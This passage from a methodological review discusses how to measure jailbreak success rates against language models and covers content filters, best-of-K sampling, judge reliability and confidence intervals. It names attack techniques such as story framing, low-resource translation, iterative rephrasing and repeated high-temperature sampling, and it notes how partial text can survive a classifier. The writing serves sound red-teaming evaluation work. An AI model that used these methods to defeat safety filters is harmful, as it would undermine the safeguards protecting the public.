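Researchers can measure a filter's effect directly by adding one themselves. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attacks on five open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, using 417 harmful requests. It then applied six filters to the prompts and, where the filter allowed it, the replies.

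They argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if the prompt and the reply both get past the filter and the reply is harmful. Their main tables instead report the "pass rate", which is the share of prompts where the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. This includes prompts that the model refused. On GPT-4o, for example, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 5% of requests with no added filter, but its pass rate with Meta's LlamaGuard filter was 13%. Most of that 13% must have been attacks that failed even without the filter.

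The two published rates limit what the success rate could be with the filter in place, just as the source and target rates limited the share of requests that could have succeeded on both models. The next table gives these limits for CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks and succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless requests.

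| Filter added to GPT-4o | Pass rate | Possible success rate | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 100% | 71% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41% | 12% to 41% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 13% | 0% to 13% | 6% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 2% | 0% to 2% | 14% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same attack on the same model could have a success rate of 71% or 0%, depending on the filter. PromptGuard caught every attack but also flagged every harmless request, which makes it worthless in practice. InjecGuard looks excellent here but caught only 47% of plain harmful requests in the separate test. Providers need filters that customers will tolerate, so a tester can't assume that a commercial service uses the strictest one available.

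Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems fair for attacks that weren't designed with filters in mind, which includes most of those they tested, but their results are weaker evidence about attackers who know a filter is there. Their "unfiltered" results for GPT-4o also come from a commercial service, so the model may still have had some filtering even without the added filter.

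A filter can also change which of two attacks looks better. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports single-query success rates with several input filters. On one of its two models, an attack called Adaptive succeeded 83.3% of the time with no filter, and one called DSN 79.3%. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, left Adaptive at 83.3% and cut DSN to 0.7%. Another filter, abbreviated PG, cut Adaptive to 0% but DSN only to 36.3%. Someone comparing the two attacks on a closed service could find either one ahead, depending on the filter, and couldn't tell that the filter was the reason.

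Testers can guard against this by running the same frozen prompts on an open model with and without a known filter. This shows how sensitive each attack is to filtering, though not which filter a commercial service uses.

Researchers found a similar gap between laboratory models and commercial services when studying image classifiers. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent altered images to services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using 180 combinations of source model, training data and attack. Of the six earlier laboratory findings they checked, one held up on the services, two held up partly, and three did not. For example, laboratory studies had found that simpler source models gave better transfer, but on the services a source model of medium depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones.

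Errors were also harder to define on the image-labelling services. Amazon's system labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. The top label isn't wrong, but it differs from the researchers' answer key, so Mao and colleagues had to adapt their measures of success. Testers face the same problem with chatbots when a reply is neither an answer nor a refusal.

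### Scoring replies that are neither answers nor refusals

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts, one per request, to a closed model and gets the following results:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Full harmful answer from the named model | 24 |
| Refusal written by the model | 44 |
| No text, blocked by a filter | 20 |
| Harmful text cut off by a filter | 4 |
| Text cut off at the length limit before anything harmful | 3 |
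| Timeout or server error | 3 |
| Full harmful answer from a substitute model | 2 |

The same 100 responses can give three different attack success rates, depending on how the tester counts them. If only full answers from the named model count as successes, and everything else counts as a failure, the rate is 24%. If the tester's script drops the 23 requests that returned no text because of a block or an error, the rate rises to 31.2% (24 out of 77). If the script also counts the four partial answers and the two from a substitute model as successes, the rate is 39.0% (30 out of 77).

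Dropping blocked requests can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another service has no filter, and the same prompts get 28 full answers and 72 refusals. The filtered service looks safer if blocked requests count as failed attacks (24% against 28%), but less safe if they are dropped (31.2% against 28%), because dropping them removes the filter's contribution to safety.

The model's own decision on blocked requests is unknown, so a researcher interested in the model alone would do better to report a range than the 31.2% that comes from leaving those requests out. That figure would be the model's own rate only if the model complied with blocked prompts as often as with the others, which is doubtful because a filter picks out particular kinds of prompt. Without the filter, the model might have complied with none of the 20 blocked prompts or all of them, so its own rate lies between 24% and 44%,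 leaving aside the few other odd cases.

The following rules treat the service as the thing under test, which is usually the right choice for a transfer rate:

| What comes back | How to score it |
|---|---|
| No text, with a refusal marker or a policy error | Failure. Record the policy area. |
| No text because the length limit ran out | Not yet a result. Raise the limit for every prompt and run the test again. |
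| Text cut off at the length limit | As above. Judge the longer reply. |
| Text cut off by a filter | Judge the text that arrived, and report these cases separately. |
| Timeout, rate limit or server error | Resend the same prompt. If it keeps failing, leave it out and say how many there were. |
| Reply from a substitute model | Not a success for the named model. Report it separately. |

Resending a prompt after a timeout is harmless because the tester hasn't seen an answer, but resending after a block gives the attack an extra attempt, which the tester would also have to give every other prompt.

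Length limits are easy to overlook. *Responses API* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes replies in which hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, leaving no visible message. OpenAI marks such a reply as incomplete and gives different reasons for running out of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and for triggering a content filter. A tester can tell the two apart by saving the reason along with the text. Wu and colleagues set a limit of 512 tokens unless a model's interface required something else. That is enough for most short answers, but if a model reasons at length, some attacks that would have succeeded could produce empty replies.

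Partial answers are the hardest to score. Anthropic tells developers to discard any text that arrived before a classifier stopped the reply. An attacker would keep it, so a tester should judge whether the fragment was already useful. The result also depends on how the tester collects replies. If a customer has switched on a substitute model and asks for the whole reply at once, Anthropic removes the original model's unfinished text. If the customer instead receives the reply word by word, the unfinished text stays and the substitute continues from it, so a single reply can combine text from two models, and neither would necessarily have written it alone.

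In an attack that takes several messages, once a substitute model has answered, Anthropic may send later messages straight to it for about an hour, bypassing the original model. Those replies lack the usual marker showing where one model took over from another, so the tester has to check the model's name on every reply, not just the final one.

Automated scripts can misclassify refusals in two ways. When a tester sends prompts in a batch, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded", meaning only that the service processed it. A script could count this status as a successful jailbreak, or check only for errors and miss the refusal. Second, some judges look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because an empty reply contains no such phrase, these judges would score it as a successful jailbreak unless the tester handled empty replies first.

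### Changes over time

A result on a closed model also needs a date. Providers often offer a model under both a general name, which they can redirect to a newer version, and a dated name, which identifies a fixed snapshot. Xin and colleagues name the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much more useful to someone trying to repeat the test than the abbreviated "GPT-4o" in Wu and colleagues' result tables.

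Even a dated model name may fix only the model, because the filters around it can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic says that it keeps measuring and refining its safeguards' false-alarm rates. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks on GPT-5.3-Codex with request-level checks, so the same prompt to the same model could have had a different outcome before and after the change. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that the company added with GPT-5, so comparing GPT-5 with an older model partly compares services with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened protections again for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level of cyber capability.

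Testers also now get different information about refusals. In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic showed an example response that gave only "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and warned developers that there would be no further message. In the later guide, refusals on every model come with a field for the policy area and an explanation. A tester who ran the same prompts before and after this change could explain far more of the later failures, even if their rate stayed the same.

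Anthropic has also changed which model it suggests as an alternative. In October 2025, its *Handling stop reasons* recommended Sonnet 4 to developers who met frequent refusals on Sonnet 4.5. By May 2026, it recommended Haiku 4.5. This advice matters to testers because a developer who follows it changes the target model, perhaps without mentioning it in a paper.

When a provider eventually withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it again, and the saved replies are the only evidence left. Other researchers can score those replies with a different judge, but they can't try a new attack on the model or check whether a filter blocked the old one. This is a good reason to save full responses, including status fields and the name of the model that answered, rather than just the final labels.

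The same prompt can also produce different replies when nothing has changed, even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, cite earlier evidence that two dated versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies at temperature 0, and they argue that a single reply is not enough to judge a prompt. Wu and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0, which reduces this variation but may not remove it in a commercial service.

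A tester can separate ordinary variation from a real change in the service by sending a fixed set of prompts more than once. Suppose the tester sends 100 prompts to the target twice on the same day, and six switch between success and failure. A month later, the tester sends them again, and 26 have switched. The service has probably changed, even if the overall success rate is the same because equal numbers switched in each direction.

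The fixed set should include plain harmful requests, attack prompts that worked before, and harmless requests on similar topics. If the harmless requests also start to fail, the provider may have tightened a filter. If only the attack prompts fail, the provider may have trained the model or a filter against that particular attack. Neither pattern is conclusive, but both are more informative than a drop in a single success rate.

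### How the tester's account affects the result

Providers can restrict or remove a tester's access, and a jailbreak test looks much like the abuse they are trying to catch. When OpenAI suspects abuse, it may delay replies or, in serious cases, block the user. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to some models, and requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. Anthropic charges for some refusals, even when the model wrote nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

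The test can therefore change the system it is measuring. Suppose a tester runs method A on 100 requests and 25 succeed. The tester then starts on method B, but the provider cuts off access after 40 requests, 12 of which succeeded. Counting the remaining 60 as failures gives method B a success rate of 12%, compared with 25% for method A. This is misleading, because method A's prompts helped to trigger the cut-off. Counting only the 40 requests that went through is fairer and puts method B ahead at 30%, but those 40 may have been easier than the rest. Alternating between the methods, with the requests in random order, would have exposed both to the same risk of being cut off.

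Two customers can also face different safeguards on the same model on the same day. OpenAI applies extra measures to individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it to retain none of their data. These customers may also learn less about a block, because OpenAI omits the short explanation that it can otherwise include in a safety alert.

Cybersecurity professionals can apply for special access to OpenAI's models through its Trusted Access programme, and eligible biology researchers may be able to apply for a separate version. Developers who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining the cybersecurity programme. According to OpenAI, organisations with managed accounts can use Trusted Access only for approved internal work and can't extend it to customers or third parties. Other researchers therefore can't repeat a vetted tester's experiment unless they also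 qualify.

A success rate from a vetted account may not apply to the service that ordinary customers use. OpenAI's responses include a field showing which cyber access programme is in force: "standard", "daybreak_blue" or "daybreak_red". Testers should publish this value next to the model's name. The request ID and exact time are also worth keeping, since OpenAI asks for both when a customer reports a mistaken block.

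Vetted access could also help with the problem that Wu and colleagues couldn't solve. A tester could send the same frozen prompts through a standard account and a vetted one. If the provider confirmed that both accounts reached the same model, any large difference in the results would probably come from the safeguards.

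## How many attempts count, and how uncertain the rate is

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. The tester can send the same prompt to the target more than once, try several prompts for each request, or search for longer on the source model. Only some of these extra attempts use the target's responses.

| Extra attempts | Example | Does the tester use the target's responses? |
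|---|---|---|
| Search steps on the source | 500 steps instead of 100 | No |
| Restarts of the search | Three separate runs | Only if the target's results decide which run to report |
| Candidate prompts | Ten wordings of one request | Only if the tester picks among them by their results on the target |
| Repeated responses | One frozen prompt sent 50 times | Yes, to find a success |
| Revisions | A new wording after each refusal | Yes, to write the next prompt |

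Sending a frozen prompt 50 times still measures transfer, unlike revising it after each refusal, because the target's responses never change the prompt.

### Longer searches on the source

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of comparing attacks after an equal number of search steps. A step can take twice as long in one attack as in another, and an attacker cares about success within the time available. When they instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, one that had been slightly behind at equal steps moved ahead because it ran nearly twice as fast. With enough time, its success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

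They also found that success on the source is a poor signal for when to stop the search. The altered images fooled the source models almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On a target trained to resist such attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the search's own measure kept improving. A tester can fix the running time in advance to avoid using the target to choose a stopping point.

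Suya and colleagues acknowledge that run time depends on hardware, but they recommend reporting it alongside the number of queries for attacks that query the target. Run time is still worth reporting for chatbots, where searches can be very slow. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured about 60 hours on one graphics processor for a gradient-based search on Llama-2-7B in *Don't Say No*.

### From one response to K responses

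A one-shot rate uses one prompt and one response per request. A best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds.

Suppose each response to a prompt has probability p of succeeding, whatever happened on the other attempts. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

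1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The table gives other values.

| Chance of success per response | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

The formula doesn't apply to attacks that revise their prompts, because each attempt then depends on the earlier ones. It also fails if the target gives the same reply every time, or if the provider cuts off the account partway through.

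### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula describes one request. Applying it to the average success rate of a whole set can be badly wrong, because some requests are much harder than others. Here are three sets of requests, each with a one-shot rate of 10%:

| Chance of success per response | Best-of-10 rate |
|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 65% |
| 20% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 45% |
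| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% |

In the last set, extra attempts don't raise the success rate. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives the general best-of-K rate as 1 − E[Pᴷ], where P is a request's chance of getting a safe response and E is the average over requests. If responses are independent, putting the average one-shot rate into the simpler formula can overstate the best-of-K rate but never understate it.

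The requests that are hardest to jailbreak determine how fast the success rate approaches 100%. Halder and colleagues show that, after a large number of attempts K, the share of requests still without a success is roughly proportional to K^(−ν) × e^(−μK), where ν and μ depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the share falls slowly. If even the safest request has a real chance of an unsafe response, μ is positive and the share soon falls close to zero.

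In their experiments, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B showed the fast pattern under Zou and colleagues' attack, with roughly a 10% chance of an unsafe response even on the safest requests. A stronger closed model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, showed the slow pattern. A tester therefore can't assume that success grows with K on a closed target the way it does on an open source model.

The remedy is to collect several responses to each request and record how many succeed. If c out of m responses succeeded, the chance that K of them picked at random include a success is

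1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A request with one success in 50 responses, for instance, adds 20% of a success to the best-of-10 rate. Averaging over the requests gives an estimate for every K up to 50 from a single set of responses, and readers can compare it with another paper's result at whatever K that paper used.

### 392 responses against one

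Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model chooses its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model, they reported an ASR of 0.89, against 0.31 for the gradient-based search of Zou and colleagues, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize this comparison for setting 392 responses against one.

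Generation Exploitation collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to label. The gradient-based search took 500 steps for each request, but the model responded only once, to the final prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a single-response rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would nearly always count as a success for the first method and a failure for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison could have used 392 of the 500 prompts that the gradient-based search produced.

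They then repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses under every setting and calculated the one-shot and best-of-49 rates for each. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance adds a great deal to the best-of-49 rate, though it adds little to the one-shot rate. Most of the method's apparent strength therefore came from combining varied output with many attempts.

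These figures also show the effect of unequal difficulty. If every request had a 20% chance of success per response, almost all would succeed within 392 responses. The reported 89% suggests that a minority had almost no chance of success, although the scoring model may also have missed some successes.

### Repeating the request with no jailbreak

Plain requests are also more likely to succeed at least once when they are repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, repeating each one 50 times at temperature 2.0 with no jailbreak. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests.

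The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested on the same model reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. Plain requests reached 31% in their tests, with a single response to each. The best jailbreak seems to add 57 percentage points over that baseline, but only five over the 83% that plain requests reached with 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable because their judge differed from Chu and colleagues', though they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, so repeating the plain request may have worked better than using them.

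Many of those 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and temperature 2.0 is unusually high. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar effect with 50 harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of the plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B with one response each, but half succeeded with 100 responses each, even by the lowest count from the paper's three judges.

The judge's mistakes also inflate a best-of-K rate, because each extra response is another chance to wrongly record a success. A judge that is accurate enough for a one-shot rate may therefore be useless for a best-of-100 rate. If it wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as a success after 100 responses.

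### A change of budget that reversed a ranking

The same paper shows how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison between two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of the 50 requests with one response per request. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64%, but it had five separate searches per request, each with up to five rounds of rephrasing.

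The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting, which had led by 32 points, now trailed by 50.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the number of responses. Cutting five searches to one also removed four of the rewriting attack's starting points, and each rephrasing depends on the one before, so the attack may have tried quite different prompts. The new budgets still differ in computing time, because the rewriting attack makes extra model calls to rephrase and check prompts. The researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment and don't claim statistical significance. The result still shows that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

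DeepInception's own improvement is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed, from one to five. By the formula, the rate would have risen from 32% to 85% if all requests had been equally difficult. The actual rate of 66% is consistent with some requests being much harder than others, though with 50 requests and a single run, chance could explain part of the difference.

Both this paper and Chouldechova and colleagues used open-weight targets, so their results don't show how much extra attempts help against a closed service. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes some closed models. It reports one attack's success rate with a single query and with the maximum number of queries allowed:

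| Closed target | One query | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8% | 8% |

Allowing more queries doesn't change the order of the models, but it does change the ratios between their success rates. The attack succeeds about 22 times as often on GPT-3.5 as on Claude Sonnet 4 with one query, and about 12 times as often with the maximum number of queries. A claim about how many times safer one model is than another therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

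### The best prompt and the average prompt

An attack that tries several prompts can have three different success rates. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and prompt B succeeds on 30 different ones. The average rate per prompt is 35%, the best prompt's rate is 40%, and at least one prompt works on 70% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "Top-1" for both the second and third kinds of rate.

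Zhou and colleagues report an average and a maximum for their transfer test. They prepared prompts on Llama or Vicuna, sent them to GPT-3.5, and collected one response for each combination of prompt and request. One judge searched only for refusal phrases, and the other combined three automated checks.

| Source model | Judge | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal phrases | 43.0% | 87% |
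| Llama | Combined checks | 50.1% | 95% |
| Vicuna | Refusal phrases | 54.3% | 90% |
| Vicuna | Combined checks | 59.6% | 93% |

With Llama as the source model and success judged by refusal phrases, the same experiment could support a claim of 43% or 87%. The 43% is the estimated success rate for a prompt picked at random from those this method produces. The 87% is the rate for the best prompt, chosen after trying them all on GPT-3.5. In their discussion, Zhou and colleagues emphasize the maximum, which they describe as close to 100%.

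Some of the gap between an average and a maximum can come from luck. If 20 prompts all had a true success rate of 43% and a tester tried each on 100 requests, the best would typically score about 52%. A score of 87% is far above that, so the prompts almost certainly differed in quality. A tester can remove the effect of luck by picking the best prompt on one set of requests and reporting its rate on another.

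A tester who chooses a prompt by its results on the source model, so that the target doesn't influence the choice, may miss the prompt that transfers best. Zhou and colleagues found that even on the source model, the prompt that scored best on the search's own measure did not have the highest success rate. They checked this with the older search by Zou and colleagues, sampling 50 prompts after every 25 steps. Two papers can therefore report different rates from the same search if one uses the last prompt and the other tests many prompts and reports the best.

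The 87% success rate also depended on the target's settings, and fell to zero when the conversation began with GPT-3.5's default system prompt. Neither the new method nor the older one transferred to the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini models tested.

### How precise a rate is

Even when the number of attempts is clear, a rate from a limited set of requests is only an estimate. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success probabilities that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a common choice for percentages, includes every probability p for which

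(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n,

where r is the observed rate and n is the number of requests. The 1.96 makes it a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 200 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |
| 7 of 50 | 14.0% | 7% to 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 10% to 70% |

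With 50 requests, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate nearly twice as high. Even a model that refuses all 50 could have a true rate of several per cent. The last row shows the likely count behind FlipAttack's conditional transfer rate in the *SEMA* experiment. That rate is too imprecise to rank FlipAttack against any other attack.

These intervals treat the requests as independent draws from a larger population. Near-duplicates make the intervals too narrow, because 20 versions of one request provide little more information than one version. AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which is why *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses a subset of 50 requests.

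When two methods are tested on the same requests, comparing their separate intervals ignores how the results differ on each request. In the earlier worked example, the target answered 30 of 200 plain requests and 40 of the same 200 with method A's prompts. The intervals, 11% to 21% and 15% to 26%, overlap. But with method A's prompts, the target answered 15 requests it hadn't answered in plain form, and failed to answer five that it had. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The tester needs the label for each request to calculate this, so published percentages are not enough.

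### One universal prompt is one draw of the method

A Wilson interval covers uncertainty from the choice of requests, but not from the search that produced the prompt. A search usually involves random choices, so running it again gives a different prompt. Testing one universal prompt on 200 requests therefore gives 200 results for that prompt but only one for the search method, and shows very little about how much the method's results vary from run to run.

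Yang and colleagues ran each search three times, so their results show how large this variation can be. With Llama-3 as the source, the original search averaged 46.8% on GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points between runs. With Llama-2 as the source, it averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points.

All the runs used the same 200 requests, so differences between requests can't explain the spread. If the three prompts from Llama-3 had been equally good, random variation in GPT-3.5's replies would have produced a standard deviation of 3.5 points at most. Nearly all of the observed 17.9 points must therefore come from differences between the prompts. A paper based on a single search could easily have reported 30% or 65% for the same method.

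The variation also affects how much an average of three runs can show. On GPT-3.5, the new search by Yang and colleagues averaged 72.2% with a standard deviation of 7.8, which was 25 points higher than the original. The standard error of that lead is about 11 points, so three runs per method give fairly weak evidence of a real difference. There is little doubt about the lead on Vicuna, where the new search averaged 88.2% and the original 17.8%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 4.2. The new search also did better on every target with both source models, so it is probably better in general, but the size of its advantage on GPT-3.5 is uncertain.

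The GPT-4 result has the same problem. The 13.5% is an average over three runs, so 27 of 200 is an equivalent count rather than an observed one. The standard deviation between runs was 4.9 percentage points, so if the interval of 9% to 19% came from a single run, it would understate the uncertainty in the method's success rate.

Results that are consistent on the source model can vary widely on other models. The new search's standard deviation was only 0.3 points on its source, Llama-3, but 22.3 points when the same prompts were used on Yi-1.5-9B, one of the open targets. A tester who checked the variation only on Llama-3 would have concluded that one run was enough.

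The problem is smaller when the tester runs a separate search for every request, because 200 requests then include 200 draws of the method and the ordinary interval covers much more of the variation. With a universal prompt, adding requests does almost nothing to reduce the variation between prompts, so the tester needs more runs. At a standard deviation of 17.9 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 10.3 points, and ten runs would reduce it to 5.7. If each search took the 60 hours that Zhou and colleagues measured, ten runs would take 600 hours on one graphics processor for a single method and source model.

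## Deciding whether a response is a success

Extra searches and requests make a success rate more precise, but they don't correct errors in the judge's labels. Switching judges can change the same attack's measured success rate from almost 100% to almost zero.

### Four kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four main ways of judging a response.

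| Judge | What it receives | What it returns | Responses that can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | The response | Success if no phrase on a list appears | Evasive or garbled replies, refusals in unusual words, full answers that happen to contain a listed phrase |
| Trained classifier | The response, often with the request | A label, or a score with a cut-off | Replies unlike its training examples, harmful answers in neutral language |
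| Prompted language model | The request, the response and written instructions | A label or a rating | Harmful answers with an apology or harmless framing around them |
| Human | The request, the response and labelling rules | A label or a rating | Harmful text after a polite refusal, technical answers the labeller can't check |

Phrase matching takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it gave a particular label. But each paper tends to use its own list of phrases. Zou and colleagues' list leaves out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words counts as a success. A longer list from a later paper includes "illegal", so a reply that complies but warns that the act is illegal counts as a refusal.

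Ran and colleagues tested 22 automated judges on 50 responses that Vicuna-13B gave to the gradient-based attack of Zou and colleagues. Human labellers had marked 31 of the 50 (62%) as successes. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. The published accuracy and precision imply that 49 of the 50 responses counted as successes under Zou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases, an attack success rate of 98%. Under another list, none did, possibly because that list includes "Sure, here is a", a common opening for a compliant answer.

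Some classifiers were built for content moderation and don't receive the request. OpenAI's moderation service was right every time it flagged a response in this test, but it found only 29% of the successes, because an answer can be useful for a harmful purpose without any violent or hateful wording. Meta's Llama Guard was the most accurate judge at 90%, while its successor was 70% accurate. The test used 50 responses from one attack on one model, so the older version may not be better in general, but a tester can't assume that the newer one is.

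How well a prompted language model judges responses depends heavily on its instructions. It may be told to decide only whether the reply answers or refuses, to decide whether the text is harmful, or to give a rating from 1 to 10. Across four prompts from the literature, the accuracy of OpenAI's chat models ranged from 46% to 74% on the same 50 responses.

Researchers usually check the other judges against human labels. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, and the labelers still need written rules, because two careful people can disagree about whether an incomplete answer counts as a success.

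### Grading usefulness as well as refusal

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that most automated judges give too much credit to any reply that isn't a refusal. They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their judge, StrongREJECT, scores refusal and usefulness separately:

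score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The variable "refused" is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model also rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the tester rescales both ratings to a 0 to 1 scale.

In the lemonade example, suppose the target lists lemons, sugar and water but gives no quantities. The judge might rate this 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, which rescale to 0.5 and 1 and average to a score of 0.75. The reply about lemonade's long history scores 0, because under the judge's instructions a reply with no helpful information counts as a refusal.

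If a tester forgot to rescale the ratings when using the formula, every response that wasn't a refusal would score at least 1 and pass a cut-off of 0.5. An average score is different from an ASR. If every response scored exactly 0.5, the average would be 0.5, but the ASR would be 0 because no response would be above the cut-off.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT and seven other judges against 1,361 responses that five hired labellers had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each about 0.01 too high. Phrase matching also tended to rank jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 in the wrong order. Its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

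StrongREJECT's average error was 0.08 overall, but 0.20 on responses that the labellers rated above zero. The overall error is lower largely because it includes plainly harmless replies, which are easier to judge. Few of the 17 jailbreaks worked on the three ordinary models in the check, so Souly and colleagues added Dolphin, an open model without safety training, to get more harmful answers. This better tested whether judges recognise harm, though Dolphin's answers may not resemble those of a jailbroken commercial system.

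They also used Dolphin to find out why judges disagreed so much. Since it doesn't refuse harmful requests, a jailbreak can affect only the quality of its answers. Of 37 jailbreaks, those that best prevented refusals on ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A search for prompts that avoid refusals on a source model can therefore produce prompts that make a target comply but leave it unable to give a useful answer.

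### Eight attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can change a comparison. It tested eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests for each. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, the classifier that Huang and colleagues used for Generation Exploitation, and Qwen3-30B, an open language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria with a cut-off of 0.5. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

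| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient-based search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
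| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first under phrase matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. To find out why, the researchers read one Vicuna response to each of the 50 requests. In 31 cases, the model had only translated the request back into English, probably because it interpreted the prompt as a translation task. These responses contained no refusal phrase, but they didn't answer the requests.

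The classifier counted 40 of the same 50 responses as successes. Since 31 were only translations, at least 21 of those 40 must have been misclassified.

The other disagreements are harder to settle. DeepInception had no successes out of 150 under the classifier and 56 under the Qwen3 judge. The classifier might miss harmful content inside a story, or the Qwen3 judge might count fiction as a success too readily. The two could also be using different definitions of success, in which case both may be right. To find the errors, someone has to choose a definition and label individual responses independently of both judges.

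There is little evidence about the Qwen3 judge's accuracy. Nobody had validated it for these responses, and the checks on the original StrongREJECT don't apply to a different model given the same instructions. In the experiment with 100 plain repetitions of each request, one researcher's informal reading put the success rate at 42%, close to the Qwen3 judge's 50% and far below the classifier's 80% and phrase matching's 100%. However, the researcher and the Qwen3 judge could still have disagreed about individual requests.

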